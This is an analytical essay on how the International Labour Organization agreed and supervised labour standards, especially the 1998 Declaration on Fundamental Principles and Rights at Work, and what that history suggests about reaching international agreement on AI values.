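# What international labour standards reveal about securing global agreement on AI values

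## The International Labour Organization and the idea of agreed AI values

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency for the world of work. It has 187 member states, according to Digital Watch's *International Labour Organization*, and since 1919 its main work has been writing international labour standards, which are treaties and guidelines on matters such as child labour, working hours, trade-union rights and safety at work. Unusually, employers' and workers' organisations vote on these texts alongside governments, an arrangement called tripartism. The ILO turns contested values into agreed wording, asks states to bind themselves to it, and then checks whether they comply. Governments and companies now face a similar task with artificial intelligence (AI). Many of them endorse fairness or human oversight, but what they have committed to do is much less clear.

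### Why governments created the ILO

The idea of international labour law is older than the organisation. Anita Ziegerhofer of the University of Graz traces it to early nineteenth-century industrialists such as Robert Owen in *International Labour Organization* (1914-1918-online, 2020). In 1900 reformers founded the International Association for Labour Legislation, a private body with an office in Basel. Its work led to two treaties in 1906, one banning white phosphorus in match-making and the other banning night work for women. The First World War stopped further progress.

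Historians differ on who revived it. Van Daele stresses the role of scholars, policy experts and politicians who already knew one another from pre-war networks. Tosstorff argues in *The International Trade-Union Movement and the Founding of the International Labour Organization* that the trade unions were the real driving force. Unions from Britain, France, Italy and Belgium met in Leeds in 1916 and drew up a programme that included the freedom to form unions, social insurance, international factory inspection and a working day of at most ten hours. They saw the programme as what workers were owed for supporting the war. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since Tosstorff accepts that the reformers indisputably played a part.

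The Paris Peace Conference took the matter up in January 1919 and gave it to a commission of fifteen under the American labour leader Samuel Gompers. The commission finished in under eight weeks, and its work became Part XIII of the Treaty of Versailles. Revolution was one reason for the hurry, according to 1914-1918-online, since the Bolsheviks held Russia and others were trying to set up soviet republics in Hungary and Bavaria. The unions had hoped the treaty itself would meet their demands. In Tosstorff's account, they instead got an institution through which they might at best obtain those demands later.

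The founders set out three reasons for the ILO in the preamble to its Constitution, and all three remain in the consolidated text (ILO, 2015). The first is humanitarian, since working conditions involved "injustice, hardship and privation to large numbers of people". The second is fear, because the same conditions caused unrest that endangered world peace. The third is economic. A nation that fails to adopt humane conditions hinders others that want to improve theirs.

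This economic reason explains why the rules had to be international, and Boockmann's *Decision-Making on ILO Conventions and Recommendations* treats it as the original motive. If one country shortens the working day, its producers' costs rise and they lose customers to competitors abroad, so the government comes under pressure to undo the reform or never to start it. Much of that disadvantage disappears if the competitors shorten their day too. People who worry about AI often describe a similar problem, in which a developer that spends time and money on safety falls behind one that does not.

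### Who votes

Each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the International Labour Conference, which meets at least once a year. Governments nominate all four, but the Constitution requires them to choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organisations. The Conference can refuse to admit a delegate it thinks a government has chosen improperly. If a government sends only one of the employer and worker delegates, that delegate may attend and speak but not vote. Delegates vote individually, so a worker delegate may vote against the government of the same country.

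A Governing Body of 56 runs the organisation between Conferences. It has 28 government members, 14 employer members and 14 worker members. Ten of the government seats belong to the states "of chief industrial importance". A permanent secretariat, the International Labour Office in Geneva, does the research and prepares the drafts.

If every delegate votes, governments hold half the votes in the full Conference, and employers and workers hold a quarter each. Adopting a standard takes two-thirds of the votes cast, so governments cannot pass one alone, even unanimously. Governments and workers together can pass one even if every employer delegate votes against it. In the committees that negotiate the wording, Boockmann explains, the rules weight the votes so that each group has equal strength, and a simple majority decides. Employers and workers acting together could therefore change a clause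 against the wishes of every government in the room.

One side outvotes the other less often than one might expect from the rules. Using data from 1960 to 1999, Boockmann found that the Conference took many of its final decisions by near-consensus. Standards about working conditions met sizeable opposition, and most of the votes against and abstentions came from employers.

### From agenda item to binding treaty

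A Convention, the ILO's name for a treaty, usually begins when the Governing Body places a subject on the agenda of a future Conference. Any government may object, but two-thirds of the delegates can vote to keep the item. The ILO's *Rules of the Game* (2019) describes the steps that follow. The Office surveys law and practice in the member states and sends out a report with a questionnaire on what a new text might contain. Governments, employers and workers send comments, and the Conference holds a first discussion. The Office then drafts a text from the conclusions and collects more comments. The Conference reviews, amends and votes on the draft at the following year's session.

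Much of the bargaining is over amendments. According to the ILO's *The role of technology in shaping treaty-making practice*, delegates submit them through an online portal, and the secretariat translates each one so that the committee can work in English, French and Spanish. Further changes appear on a screen in the meeting room as delegates propose them. UN Today's *How are international labour standards born* describes negotiations that last through the night and narrow to a few controversial issues.

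Adopting a Convention does not bind any state to its content, but it does oblige every member to bring the text before the national authority that can act on it, normally parliament, within a year of the session, or 18 months in exceptional circumstances. Governments that voted against the Convention have the same duty. If parliament declines, the government need not ratify, but when the Governing Body asks, it must still report on its law and practice on the subject and state what is preventing or delaying ratification. These duties make it harder for a government to let the matter drop unnoticed.

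Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound. A Convention normally comes into force twelve months after two members have ratified it, and takes effect for each later state twelve months after that state ratifies. Two is a very low threshold for a world treaty, so a Convention can be in force even if few states have accepted it. Under the standard clauses in ITCILO's *Final provisions of Conventions*, part of a drafting manual from the ILO's training centre, a state may give notice of withdrawal only during a one-year window that opens once every ten years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. By December 2004 the ILO had registered 7,245 ratifications and only 118 withdrawals, not counting those that followed automatically when a state ratified a newer version of a Convention.

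A state that ratifies a Convention must make it effective, which the ILO (2019) interprets in its handbook of procedures as covering practice as well as law. The state must also report regularly on its actions and give copies of its reports to employers' and workers' organisations, which are well placed to notice omissions. Independent jurists and a three-party committee of the Conference examine the record. The founders wanted a stronger sanction in reserve, and the 1919 text let the international court of the day indicate economic measures for other governments to take against a defaulting state (1914-1918-online). The present Constitution instead lets the Governing Body recommend whatever action it thinks "wise and expedient".

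### Why states cannot pick and choose

A state can join many treaties with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of particular provisions for that state alone. The ILO does not allow reservations. Its Director-General can refuse to register a ratification that contains one, and the Office has turned several away. The International Law Commission (2000), the UN body that works on codifying international law, lists cases from Poland, India and Cuba in the 1920s to Belize in 1989 in which the state either dropped the reservation or could not ratify.

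No article of the Constitution contains the ban. The ILO derives it from tripartism, an argument its director set out in 1927. Because employers and workers help to make a Convention, governments have no right to alter it afterwards by agreement among themselves, even if every government concerned consents.

Because 187 countries cannot all meet the same requirements at the same time, the Conference writes flexibility clauses into its Conventions. Some let a state exclude certain categories of worker or begin with a lower standard. Others let a state choose which parts to accept. A state ratifying the main social security Convention of 1952, for example, must accept at least three of its nine branches of benefit. ITCILO's *Drafting practice* shows that the wording of a requirement can also give states leeway. Under the 1991 Convention on hotels and restaurants, a state complies if it covers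 "the great majority of the workers concerned", and other texts ask for measures only "so far as reasonable and practicable". Minimum-wage standards require a state to have machinery for fixing a minimum wage but do not specify the amount. A state that wants to use a formal exclusion must usually declare it, and some Conventions allow this only at ratification.

The International Law Commission found the ILO's reasoning "somewhat less than convincing". It observed that a labour Convention is still a treaty between states, whoever helped to draft it, and that a declaration excluding part of a treaty is in effect a reservation, whatever it is called. The Commission has the stronger argument about the legal label. Even so, the ILO's practice changes who decides on exceptions, because employers and workers vote on every permitted one before any state ratifies, and no government can add its own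 later. The drawback is vague wording. A phrase such as "reasonable and practicable" may win a two-thirds vote because the delegates expect to interpret it differently at home.

### Conventions, Recommendations and Declarations

The ILO also adopts Recommendations, which guide national policy and are not ratified. A Recommendation needs the same two-thirds vote as a Convention, and governments must also put it before their national authorities, but they have no duty to carry it out. Often a Convention states the basic obligations and a Recommendation adopted with it supplies the detail. By the start of 2019 the ILO had adopted 189 Conventions and 205 Recommendations.

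A Declaration is a formal statement of principle by the Conference. Two matter most here. The 1944 Declaration of Philadelphia, now an annex to the ILO Constitution, opens with the principle that "labour is not a commodity". The 1998 Declaration on Fundamental Principles and Rights at Work ties a short list of core principles to ILO membership, so they apply even to states that have not ratified the related treaties.

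| Text | Can a state ratify it? | What it asks of members |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | Yes | Submission to national authorities by all; application and regular reports by those that ratify |
| Recommendation | No | Submission to national authorities; reports on request |
| Declaration | No | Respect for stated principles, with any follow-up the Conference attaches |

### What "AI values" can mean

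AI values are principles meant to govern how people build and use AI systems and how the systems behave. Familiar examples are human oversight, fairness and transparency. People who want agreement on AI values may want any of three different things.

People who call for global agreement on AI values may want states to endorse principles, as governments already have in several international statements. They may want companies to follow rules, such as testing a system before release or having a person review every dismissal that software proposes. Or they may mean the values a model is trained to show. Developers write down how they want a model to act, then train it so that its responses come closer to that description. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.

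Human oversight means different things for states, employers and AI models. For a state, it might mean promising that people will remain responsible for decisions about other people's livelihoods. For an employer, it means giving someone the time and authority to overrule the software. For a model, it means stopping when its operator tells it to. A government can make its promise even if an employer's reviewer approves two hundred dismissals an hour with little scrutiny, and a model can obey its operator perfectly even if the company using it has no rules.

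Labour standards offer a precedent for part of this. A Convention binds a state, the state legislates, and the law binds employers. AI requires a further step, from a company's rules to the conduct of a trained model, which has no close counterpart in the labour record. An employer can decide to stop hiring children and do so directly, whereas a developer who wants a model to be honest has to train it to be, and training is imperfect.

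### Agreement on principles without agreement on reasons

People disagree about religion, politics and the good life, which may make it hard to find shared values for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that people should look for fair principles that those with different moral beliefs can each endorse on reflection, rather than try to discover the true morality and build it into machines.

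One route to agreement that Gabriel considers is what the political philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which each group reasons from its own convictions and arrives at the same principle. A religious believer may oppose torture because human beings are sacred, and a secular liberal because people have rights. They can agree to ban it without settling whose reason is better. Gabriel suggests that human rights may already have such support across different traditions. He also considers asking which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and combining people's actual views through voting or a similar procedure.

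Trade unionists could sign the ILO's preamble for the sake of justice, ministers out of fear of revolution, and manufacturers to stop foreign rivals from undercutting them. This resembles an overlapping consensus, which Rawls distinguished from a mere truce that the parties keep only while it suits their interests. Some of the support for the ILO in 1919 was closer to a truce. A government that accepts labour standards because it fears revolution has less reason to honour them once the fear has passed.

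Differences over reasons also matter when a rule has to be applied. Suppose a country requests an exemption from a limit on working hours for an industry that exports nothing. A manufacturer who supported the limit to avoid being undercut by foreign competitors would have no reason to object, but someone who supported it to protect workers' health would. Agreement on AI transparency would face the same problem. One government may favour transparency so that citizens can challenge decisions made about them, and another so that officials can inspect what companies are doing. Both can sign the sentence "AI systems should be transparent", but they will disagree about who gets to see the explanation.

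### Three tests of success

The labour record may show that a method like the ILO's could produce international commitments on AI values that change what governments, companies and AI systems do, or it may mainly show the method's limits. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as success, for which there are three separate tests.

Agreement on words is the easiest kind to check, because the parties adopt a common text and the record shows who voted for it. The agreement's value depends on whether the text is precise enough that someone could violate it.

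A legal commitment is a duty that someone has accepted and that others can hold them to. A state makes one by ratifying a Convention, subject to any exclusions it has declared. In AI, the commitment might be a treaty, or a national law that gives effect to an international text.

The most important test of a commitment, and the hardest to apply, is whether it changes conduct. Employers must treat workers differently, or companies must build and run AI systems differently, from how they would have without it. For a trained model, the evidence is how it behaves in use, whatever its developer has promised in a published document.

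A country that passes one test may still fail the next, and countries do not all pass them in the same order. The ILO notes that some countries decide against ratifying a Convention but bring their laws into line with it anyway. Others ratify once most of their reforms are done, and others ratify quickly and change their law afterwards. If a country has good conditions and has ratified many Conventions, the treaties may therefore have improved its conditions, or it may have ratified them because its conditions were already good.

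## Negotiating records: how the core labour values were agreed in 1998

The ILO's clearest success at agreeing on wording came on 18 June 1998, when the International Labour Conference adopted the Declaration on Fundamental Principles and Rights at Work. The Declaration names four core labour values: freedom of association and collective bargaining, and an end to forced labour, child labour and discrimination at work. ILO treaties already covered all four. The dispute for much of the 1990s was over whether a country that violated them should lose access to foreign markets.

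### The fight over a social clause

A social clause is a trade rule that lets countries restrict imports from states that violate labour standards. The case for it follows from the economic reason in the ILO's preamble. If low standards abroad make it harder for a country to raise its own, that country has a reason to restrict imports from the states responsible. International trade unions had asked for such a clause since 1964. They saw an opportunity in the early 1990s, when governments were preparing to replace the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which was only a treaty, with the World Trade Organization (WTO), a permanent body with more power to settle disputes.

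The most detailed account of what followed is by Kari Tapiola, a Finnish trade unionist who helped to draft the unions' proposals and became the ILO's Deputy Director-General in 1996. According to his *La Declaración relativa a los principios y derechos fundamentales en el trabajo*, the workers' group on the Governing Body called in September 1993 for a world charter of workers' rights and a social clause in the new trade rules. The group wanted sanctions only if attempts at a settlement had failed. Developing countries still saw the proposal as a threat. They expected to gain from open markets at last, partly because their wages were low, and they thought the rich countries were changing the rules.

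In the United States, Congress was fighting over the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Democrats demanded labour terms, and in 1993 the Clinton administration negotiated a side agreement to satisfy them. Its drafters wanted to use international standards, but the ILO then had 173 Conventions and no list of the most important ones, as Bellace explains in *The 1998 ILO Declaration*. The drafters made their own list of eleven principles.

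Michel Hansenne, the ILO's Director-General, put the social clause before the Conference in 1994. His report offered two options. One was a declaration and a programme of action, under which states would review their progress together. The other was a Convention in which some states would give up unilateral trade restrictions and, in return, the others would commit themselves more firmly to social progress. Malaysia and Singapore led the opposition to the whole idea. Opponents proposed a resolution to bar the ILO from ever discussing the subject again. The resolution failed, but the Conference also declined to recognise any link between trade and labour standards. The employers opposed a social clause too, and let the Asian governments take the lead.

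Rich countries, employers and workers were each divided over linking trade to labour standards. The European Union favoured a link, but the United Kingdom, one of its members, strongly opposed it. French and Belgian employers did not object to a link, but the Indian workers' representative on the Governing Body did. A working party took over the subject, and by early 1995 it had banned all discussion of trade sanctions. The unions accepted the ban reluctantly, then enforced it strictly. When a speaker condemned sanctions, they raised a point of order, because the ban covered arguments on both sides.

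An ILO programme against child labour, begun in 1992, had meanwhile shown a way round the deadlock. Governments hesitated to join because they feared that admitting the problem would invite sanctions. According to Tapiola, they soon found that accepting help through the programme gave them a strong argument against sanctions.

### Copenhagen and Singapore

World leaders settled the list of values outside the ILO, at the UN's World Summit for Social Development in Copenhagen in March 1995. Juan Somavia, the Chilean diplomat who organised the summit, had warned Tapiola that bringing the social clause into it would make it fail. The leaders left the clause out and agreed on which rights were basic. According to De Wet's *Governance through Promotion and Persuasion*, 117 heads of state and government backed the text, which covers the same four categories as the later Declaration. States that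 had ratified the relevant ILO Conventions were to apply them fully, while the others were to take account of the principles in them, so a government could accept a value without accepting the treaty that spelled it out.

Accounts differ on which treaties the leaders had in mind. Bellace says they approved seven. US Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who followed the talks closely, told the Senate that the summit identified six and that the ILO's Governing Body later added the 1973 Convention on the minimum working age. His account, in *ILO Declaration on Core Labor Standards* (1998), fits the other evidence better. An ILO resolution of 1994 had named the same six, and Tapiola recalls that the minimum-age Convention's place was somewhat insecure. When the ILO began a ratification campaign in May 1995, only 21 countries had accepted all seven.

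Trade ministers took up labour standards next, at the WTO's first ministerial conference, held in Singapore in December 1996. Hansenne received an invitation, but the WTO withdrew it a day later because some of its leading members thought his presence would imply a link between trade and labour. The ministers renewed their "commitment to the observance of internationally recognized core labour standards" and named the ILO as the body competent to deal with them. They also rejected the use of labour standards for protectionist purposes and declared that nobody should question the comparative advantage of low-wage countries. They noted that the WTO and ILO secretariats would continue their existing collaboration, although according to Tapiola there was none.

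The ministers could all accept this text because they expected different things from it. Some wanted the ILO to do something constructive, and others hoped the subject would be dropped there. Hansenne concluded that the WTO would not act and that the ILO had to.

### The employers' alternative

By then the employers had a proposal. Edward Potter, who negotiated for them in 1998, credits the idea of a declaration to the US Council for International Business, which represents American employers at the ILO. According to his *U.S. Business Support for International Worker Rights*, the Council persuaded the International Organisation of Employers, which in June 1996 adopted a resolution supporting a declaration as an alternative to the social clause. The Council then tried to persuade the US Department of Labor and the unions.

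Potter has an interest in crediting the employers with the initiative, and Hansenne had already mentioned a declaration in 1994. But de Wet also traces the initiative to the employers, and Tapiola, who came from the union side, confirms that an Australian employer delegate, Bryan Noakes, wrote the first draft. Tapiola found the draft surprisingly close in substance to the unions' social clause. Employers and unions wanted much the same standards but disagreed about penalties for breaking them.

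The employers wanted the ILO to deal with the issue because they were convinced it would otherwise keep troubling the WTO. Bellace suggests that the NAFTA fight, with its eleven principles, may also have made a shorter list attractive to them. European employers also came to support the effort. Eurofound's *UNICE adopts position on international labour standards* (1998) reports that their federation, UNICE, welcomed the finished text in a position paper.

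The US government also had a domestic problem in late 1997, when the House of Representatives had too few votes to renew "fast track", the procedure under which Congress approves or rejects trade agreements without amending them. Labour provisions were a central issue. Moynihan thought that developing countries would never agree to lower their trade barriers and raise their labour standards in the same deal, and that an ILO monitoring system might get American trade policy moving again. The administration backed the Declaration strongly, although the United States had ratified only one of the seven core Conventions. Bellace points out that US law already required most of what the Declaration covered, with freedom of association the controversial exception.

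### Two years of talks

Tapiola and Francis Maupain, the ILO's Legal Adviser, ran the consultations and kept the parties apart for much of the time. About a dozen people from the employers' and workers' groups would meet for two days, first separately and then together, with no joint report. The Office gave them papers that mixed acceptable and contentious points and presented every point as an option. The first meeting with governments as full participants was a disaster because nobody wanted to think aloud in front of the others. Later, Tapiola kept a draft of the Declaration in his office, where delegates could read it but not copy it.

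The Governing Body had meanwhile ruled out two stronger ideas for forced labour, child labour and discrimination. One was to extend the work of the Committee on Freedom of Association, which hears complaints about trade-union rights, to these three categories. The other was to create a similar committee for them. The majority wanted no new supervisory machinery. The negotiators turned instead to the ILO's existing power, under Article 19 of its Constitution, to ask countries for reports on treaties they have not ratified.

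Another WTO ministerial conference was due in May 1998, and ambassadors in Geneva knew that the labour issue would come up there again if the ILO had no progress to report. In March the ILO's Governing Body put the matter on the agenda of the International Labour Conference under the cautious title "Consideration of a possible Declaration of principles".

| Party | Wanted | Feared | Got |
|---|---|---|---|
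| US government | A monitored set of core standards that would ease the passage of trade deals at home | An ILO text that ruled out trade measures | Reports on states that had not ratified, and a ban limited to "protectionist" uses |
| US and international employers | A credible alternative that kept labour issues out of the WTO | Sanctions, and treaty duties in countries that had not ratified | Principles without a new complaints procedure |
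| Unions | Effective respect for the four categories everywhere, with sanctions in reserve | A declaration that nobody applied, or one that protected low-wage competition | A duty on every member and regular reports, but no sanctions |
| Developing-country governments | Labour standards kept out of trade rules | Disguised protectionism and new conditions on trade or aid | A paragraph protecting comparative advantage, but no ban on every trade use |

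Developing countries also disagreed about whether to strengthen the ILO. According to Tapiola, some governments were willing to see it do more, provided trade stayed out of it, while others wanted neither a trade link nor a stronger ILO.

### The devices that made agreement possible

Hansenne kept the list short, which left out important subjects such as safety and health. Bellace attributes the short list to a shrewd reading of what the Conference would accept. Defenders of the list offered the more principled reason that the four categories are "enabling" rights, which allow workers to bargain for everything else. Bellace's explanation is more convincing. De Wet doubts the defenders' reason because a ban on child labour aims at a result just as a safety rule does, and the ILO's preamble refers to health and safety at least as strongly as to most of the chosen values.

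The parties also agreed on principles and left the detailed rules in the Conventions. Employers would not accept a declaration that brought in all the case law ILO supervisors had built up over decades. Almost any government can endorse "the effective abolition of child labour", for example, but applying it means deciding the minimum age for each kind of work and how much allowance to make for poor countries. Some lawyers later argued that the vagueness of the principles weakened the Conventions themselves.

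The next device was to base the duty on ILO membership. Under paragraph 2, all members, including those that have not ratified the Conventions, have an obligation "to respect, to promote and to realize, in good faith" the principles behind them. The reasoning is that a state accepts the ILO's Constitution when it joins, and the Constitution already contains these principles. The ILO had applied the same argument to trade-union rights since the early 1950s, when the Committee on Freedom of Association began hearing complaints against states whether or not they had ratified the relevant Conventions. The argument is weakest for forced labour, which the Constitution never mentions. The Office inferred a ban on forced labour from other principles, including the statement that labour is not a commodity.

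The Legal Adviser told the negotiating committee that the Declaration was a non-binding political statement and created no new obligations under treaties a state had not ratified. Yet it declares that members have an obligation. In de Wet's reading, this combination makes the Declaration more persuasive, because a government can call it non-binding but cannot so easily disown what it says.

The follow-up was mild enough for most governments to accept. States that had not ratified all the core Conventions would report every year on changes in their law and practice. The Director-General would also publish an annual global report on one of the four categories, returning to each every four years. The annex calls the follow-up "strictly promotional" and bars it from re-examining cases that the ILO's existing supervisory bodies handle. It was meant to identify where countries needed help. Moynihan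 hoped that it might one day include inspections, and some developing countries feared something similar.

### One paragraph and one word

The parties bargained hardest over the last paragraph, which dealt with trade. Chakravarthi Raghavan, a journalist covering the talks from Geneva, was evidently sympathetic to the developing countries. Just before the Conference opened, Raghavan (1998), in *Labour*, described a draft that barred members from relying on the Declaration to adopt protectionist trade measures or measures that questioned other countries' comparative advantage. The Office had separated this paragraph from the rest with three asterisks because the parties had not agreed to include it. The United States, France and the unions opposed any such reference, while developing countries would not accept a declaration without one.

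Much of the argument was about where to put the reference to trade. A declaration's preamble gives the reasons for it, and its operative paragraphs state what the Conference declares and decides. The United States, the employers and the unions argued that trade lay outside the ILO's competence. If the reference had to stay, they wanted it in the preamble, where it would carry less weight. Mexico wanted it in the operative paragraphs to "close the door" on any country citing the Declaration to justify import restrictions under the exceptions in Article XX of the GATT. New Zealand supported the developing countries and recalled that other governments had misused health and food standards to keep out imports.

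The negotiators also disagreed over the word "protectionist". A ban on using the Declaration for any trade purpose would cover every import restriction based on labour rights, whereas a ban on using it for *protectionist* trade purposes would let a government argue that its restriction defended workers abroad and not its own industry. Several developing countries objected that nobody could reliably identify a protectionist measure and that it was unclear who would decide. Egypt wanted to go further and exclude any new condition that might limit a poor country's development.

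Each side won one of the two points. Paragraph 5 is operative, as the developing countries demanded, and it protects every country's comparative advantage. But it stresses only that "labour standards should not be used for protectionist trade purposes", the qualification that the United States and the unions wanted. The ILO's lawyers thought the clause had no legal function, because a non-binding text could not authorise trade sanctions anyway. One government compared it to "building a dam in the desert" (Politakis, 2022, *The Recognition of Occupational Safety and Health as a Fundamental Principle*). Politakis, who was the ILO's Legal Adviser when he wrote this, accepts that the clause mattered politically because it reflected real discomfort among governments.

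Even this compromise nearly failed. The committee overran its timetable, and the unions walked out at midnight on the last Saturday, with the employers' full understanding. The two groups had agreed with each other, while the governments were still arguing without making progress. On Sunday the chair, the Canadian ambassador Mark Moher, worked on a new text with Maupain. On Monday morning he circulated it as a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, with a deadline at the end of the day.

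Many of the government representatives were WTO ambassadors who did not know the ILO's procedures. Some were surprised that employers and workers could outvote them. The committee rejected every amendment to the disputed passages and adopted the text by 26,800 weighted votes to 315, with 2,520 abstentions. The unions ended up supporting a paragraph based on the Singapore wording on trade, which they had vowed at the start of the session never to accept.

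### Why 273 votes to none was a narrow result

The ILO's officials expected the full Conference to adopt the Declaration by consensus. As the president was about to bring down the gavel, the Egyptian labour minister, Ahmed El-Amawy, went to the rostrum and asked for a vote. Bill Brett, the workers' spokesman, demanded that the vote be recorded by name, then saw that the hall was half empty. Officials fetched delegates from the cafés. Tapiola heard that they also brought some back from the airport, though he does not vouch for the story.

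The Declaration was adopted with 273 votes in favour, none against and 43 abstentions. Abstentions do not count towards an ILO quorum, so the vote met the quorum of 264 by a margin of nine.

If all 43 abstainers had voted no, the Declaration would still have passed easily, by 273 votes to 43, or 86% of the votes cast, and their votes would have counted towards the quorum. If ten supporters had abstained, only 263 valid votes would have remained and the result would have been void, even with no votes against. Opponents could not defeat the Declaration by voting no, but they had a chance if enough delegates abstained or stayed away. In a second *Labour* report, written the day after the vote, Raghavan (1998) goes a little too far in calling a recorded abstention effectively a negative vote under the ILO's rules, although near the quorum an abstention could do more damage than a no. Several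 amendments had already failed in the negotiating committee because too few members voted, even though nobody voted against them.

De Wet and Bellace both describe the adoption as unanimous, although Bellace gives the vote count in a note. Tapiola, Raghavan and Moynihan report the same figures. "Without opposition" would be accurate only in the sense that nobody voted against the Declaration. About one in seven of the delegates who took part declined to support it, and a government forced the vote because there was no consensus. The margin was thin partly because many delegates had gone home.

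Raghavan names 19 governments that abstained, including Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other Arab states, as well as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Vietnam, Myanmar, Pakistan, Mexico and Peru. Each government had two votes, so these 19 could account for 38 of the 43 abstentions.

Some of the yes votes were reluctant. Some developing countries, including several in Asia, said they had voted in favour to stop the United States and others from taking labour standards back to the WTO. If just five of these governments had abstained with both their votes, the Declaration would have lost ten votes and failed.

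### Adding safety and health in 2022

The list stayed at four values for 24 years. On 10 June 2022 the Conference added "a safe and healthy working environment", this time by consensus. The ILO had been concerned with safety since 1919, and the preamble to its Constitution already mentioned it, so the new value could be justified by the same membership argument as the others. The legal change was half a dozen words in paragraph 2.

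Agreeing on those words took three years. An ILO commission suggested the addition in January 2019, and the Office put it into a draft declaration for the organisation's centenary that June. Politakis reports that the workers wanted the Conference to recognise safety as a fundamental principle, and the EU governments wanted to add a right to safe and healthy conditions. The employers preferred to call promoting safety "an important foundation of decent work", and Latin American and Caribbean governments wanted no mention of the 1998 Declaration. Employers and workers then negotiated a compromise in which the centenary text would call safe and healthy conditions fundamental to decent work, and a separate resolution would ask the Governing Body to consider proposals for adding them to the list.

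The pandemic delayed the next steps. When talks resumed, delegates debated whether to write "conditions" or "environment", but the choice mattered little because the detail would come from whichever Conventions the ILO attached to the principle. They chose one from 1981, which sets out technical requirements and had 75 ratifications at the time, and one from 2006, which covers how a country manages safety as a system and had 58. The Conference called both fundamental without waiting for near-universal acceptance.

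Trade again caused difficulty, because by 2022 some 80 free trade agreements referred expressly to the 1998 Declaration. Developing countries worried that an arbitration panel might read "core labour standards" to mean whatever the ILO currently recognised, in which case a longer list would add to their obligations under agreements they had already signed. The ILO's lawyers thought this very unlikely, since most agreements named the four categories. The governments still wanted a guarantee, so the Conference added a clause stating that the amendment did not affect existing trade and investment agreements. Politakis reports wide agreement that the clause was politically essential even though it was legally unnecessary.

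A short list can therefore grow, but every contract or treaty that cites it gives someone a reason to resist changes. If companies and trade negotiators started citing an agreed list of AI values, later additions would raise the same question of whether earlier promises to follow the list also covered the new values. Safety was probably easier to add because it was a familiar value and treaties on it already existed. The amendment is weaker evidence that the ILO could add a value that was not already in its Constitution.

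### Shared values or the threat of sanctions

Some of the record supports the view that shared values produced the Declaration. The ILO had treated the four categories as fundamental for years, and world leaders had endorsed them in Copenhagen. The objections recorded in 1998 were overwhelmingly about trade, and few disputed that the values were right. The Office observed that nobody had yet argued that a member was free to use forced labour just because it had not ratified the treaty. That is modest evidence of shared values, because a government that tolerated forced labour would be unlikely to defend it publicly in Geneva.

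Shared values also cannot explain the timing, because governments professed the same values in 1994, when the Conference could agree on almost nothing, and had already professed most of them for decades. The threat of sanctions explains more. Employers promoted a declaration as an alternative to the social clause, the negotiations followed the WTO's calendar, and reluctant governments gave the threat as their reason for voting yes. Without some of those votes, the vote would have lacked a quorum.

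But in 1994 the threat of sanctions alone had produced a revolt. Between then and 1998 the ILO offered governments a list without penalties, along with help. Tapiola, drawing on his experience of collective bargaining, thinks both the threat and the offer are necessary, because governments have little reason to be constructive if they are offered only sanctions, and less reason to move if sanctions are out of the question. This fits the events better than either explanation alone. Values determined what could go on the list, and the threat made governments want an agreement in 1998.

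The 2022 amendment is the closest comparison with 1998 in which no proposal for new sanctions was pushing governments to agree. They agreed anyway, which counts in favour of shared values as the explanation. However, they were adding to an existing list, with reporting arrangements they had lived with for two decades, and this was easier than agreeing on the first list.

Governments already endorse many of the same AI values, much as they endorsed the four labour principles before 1998. If the labour case is a guide, they are more likely to agree on a common text when they expect something worse without one, such as losing access to a market. The text does not have to include that threat. To get the Declaration, the unions gave up the sanctions they had asked for in 1993, and governments that agreed to it to avoid sanctions then only had to write a report.

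## Legal disputes: what states agreed to and who may interpret it

The governments that accepted the 1998 Declaration endorsed four principles and left the detail to the Conventions. This postponed two disputes. Lawyers soon disagreed about what a state must do if it has endorsed a principle but never ratified the Convention behind it. Employers and unions disagreed about what one of the Conventions means and who has the authority to decide. This second dispute halted part of the ILO's supervision in 2012, and the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, settled some of it in May 2026.

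### Alston's objections to the Declaration

Philip Alston, a human rights lawyer at New York University, thought the Declaration had serious flaws. In *‘Core Labour Standards’ and the Transformation of the International Labour Rights Regime* (2006), he objected that the ILO was relying on principles where workers needed rights. A right gives someone a claim that others must meet, whereas a government can usually argue that it is making progress towards a principle.

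Alston also argued that the Declaration had detached its principles from the Conventions that define them, which left them "effectively undefined". He worried about enforcement because the follow-up relied on the willingness of governments. Bilateral and regional arrangements had begun to cite the ILO's principles, but nobody was checking how the principles were applied under each one. He wanted the ILO to anchor the principles in its treaties, strengthen the substance of the follow-up, survey what those other arrangements were doing, and fund this work properly.

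Brian Langille, a labour lawyer at the University of Toronto, wrote one of two replies published in 2005, *Core Labour Rights – The True Story*. He argued that Alston was comparing the Declaration with a treaty system that had never worked as well as Alston implied. The ILO had kept adopting detailed Conventions that many states did not ratify. Langille thought these four categories were well chosen because they protect people's freedom to act for themselves. He also denied that persuasion was a poor substitute for force, arguing that decent labour standards usually serve a country's own interests.

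Maupain, who had helped write the Declaration, replied in *Revitalization Not Retreat* with a mainly legal argument. A state is not bound by the details of a Convention it has not ratified, so without the Declaration's principles it would have had no commitment at all. The Declaration left the duties of ratifying states unchanged and committed the others to the principles. Maupain was defending his own work, but his argument is sound.

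Later events support Maupain's view on principles and rights, at least for most countries. Novitz and Hendy (2026), in *Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards*, count 158 ratifications of Convention No. 87, the main treaty on freedom of association. The countries that ratified it have treaty duties as well as a principle to respect, so the Declaration did not replace the treaty. Alston's objection still applies to the other 29 of the ILO's 187 members, including the United States and Brazil. A union there can complain to the Committee on Freedom of Association, but it cannot point to a duty under the Convention.

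The objection about undefined principles has held up better. The ILO has kept its principles tied to treaties, as it did when it added safety and health in 2022, but the link is looser outside the ILO. Governments would have had little need for their 2022 guarantee about existing trade agreements if it had been clear what "core labour standards" meant in those agreements and who would decide.

Alston described the Declaration's enforcement accurately, since it brought no new penalties. But he was contrasting it with the supervision of binding treaties, and that supervision failed in 2012 in a way the Declaration's critics had not expected. The evidence on scattered monitoring is mixed. Human rights courts in Europe and the Americas have reached similar views on the right to strike, partly because they consult the same ILO decisions. However, these courts publish their reasons, and Alston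 was worried about looser arrangements.

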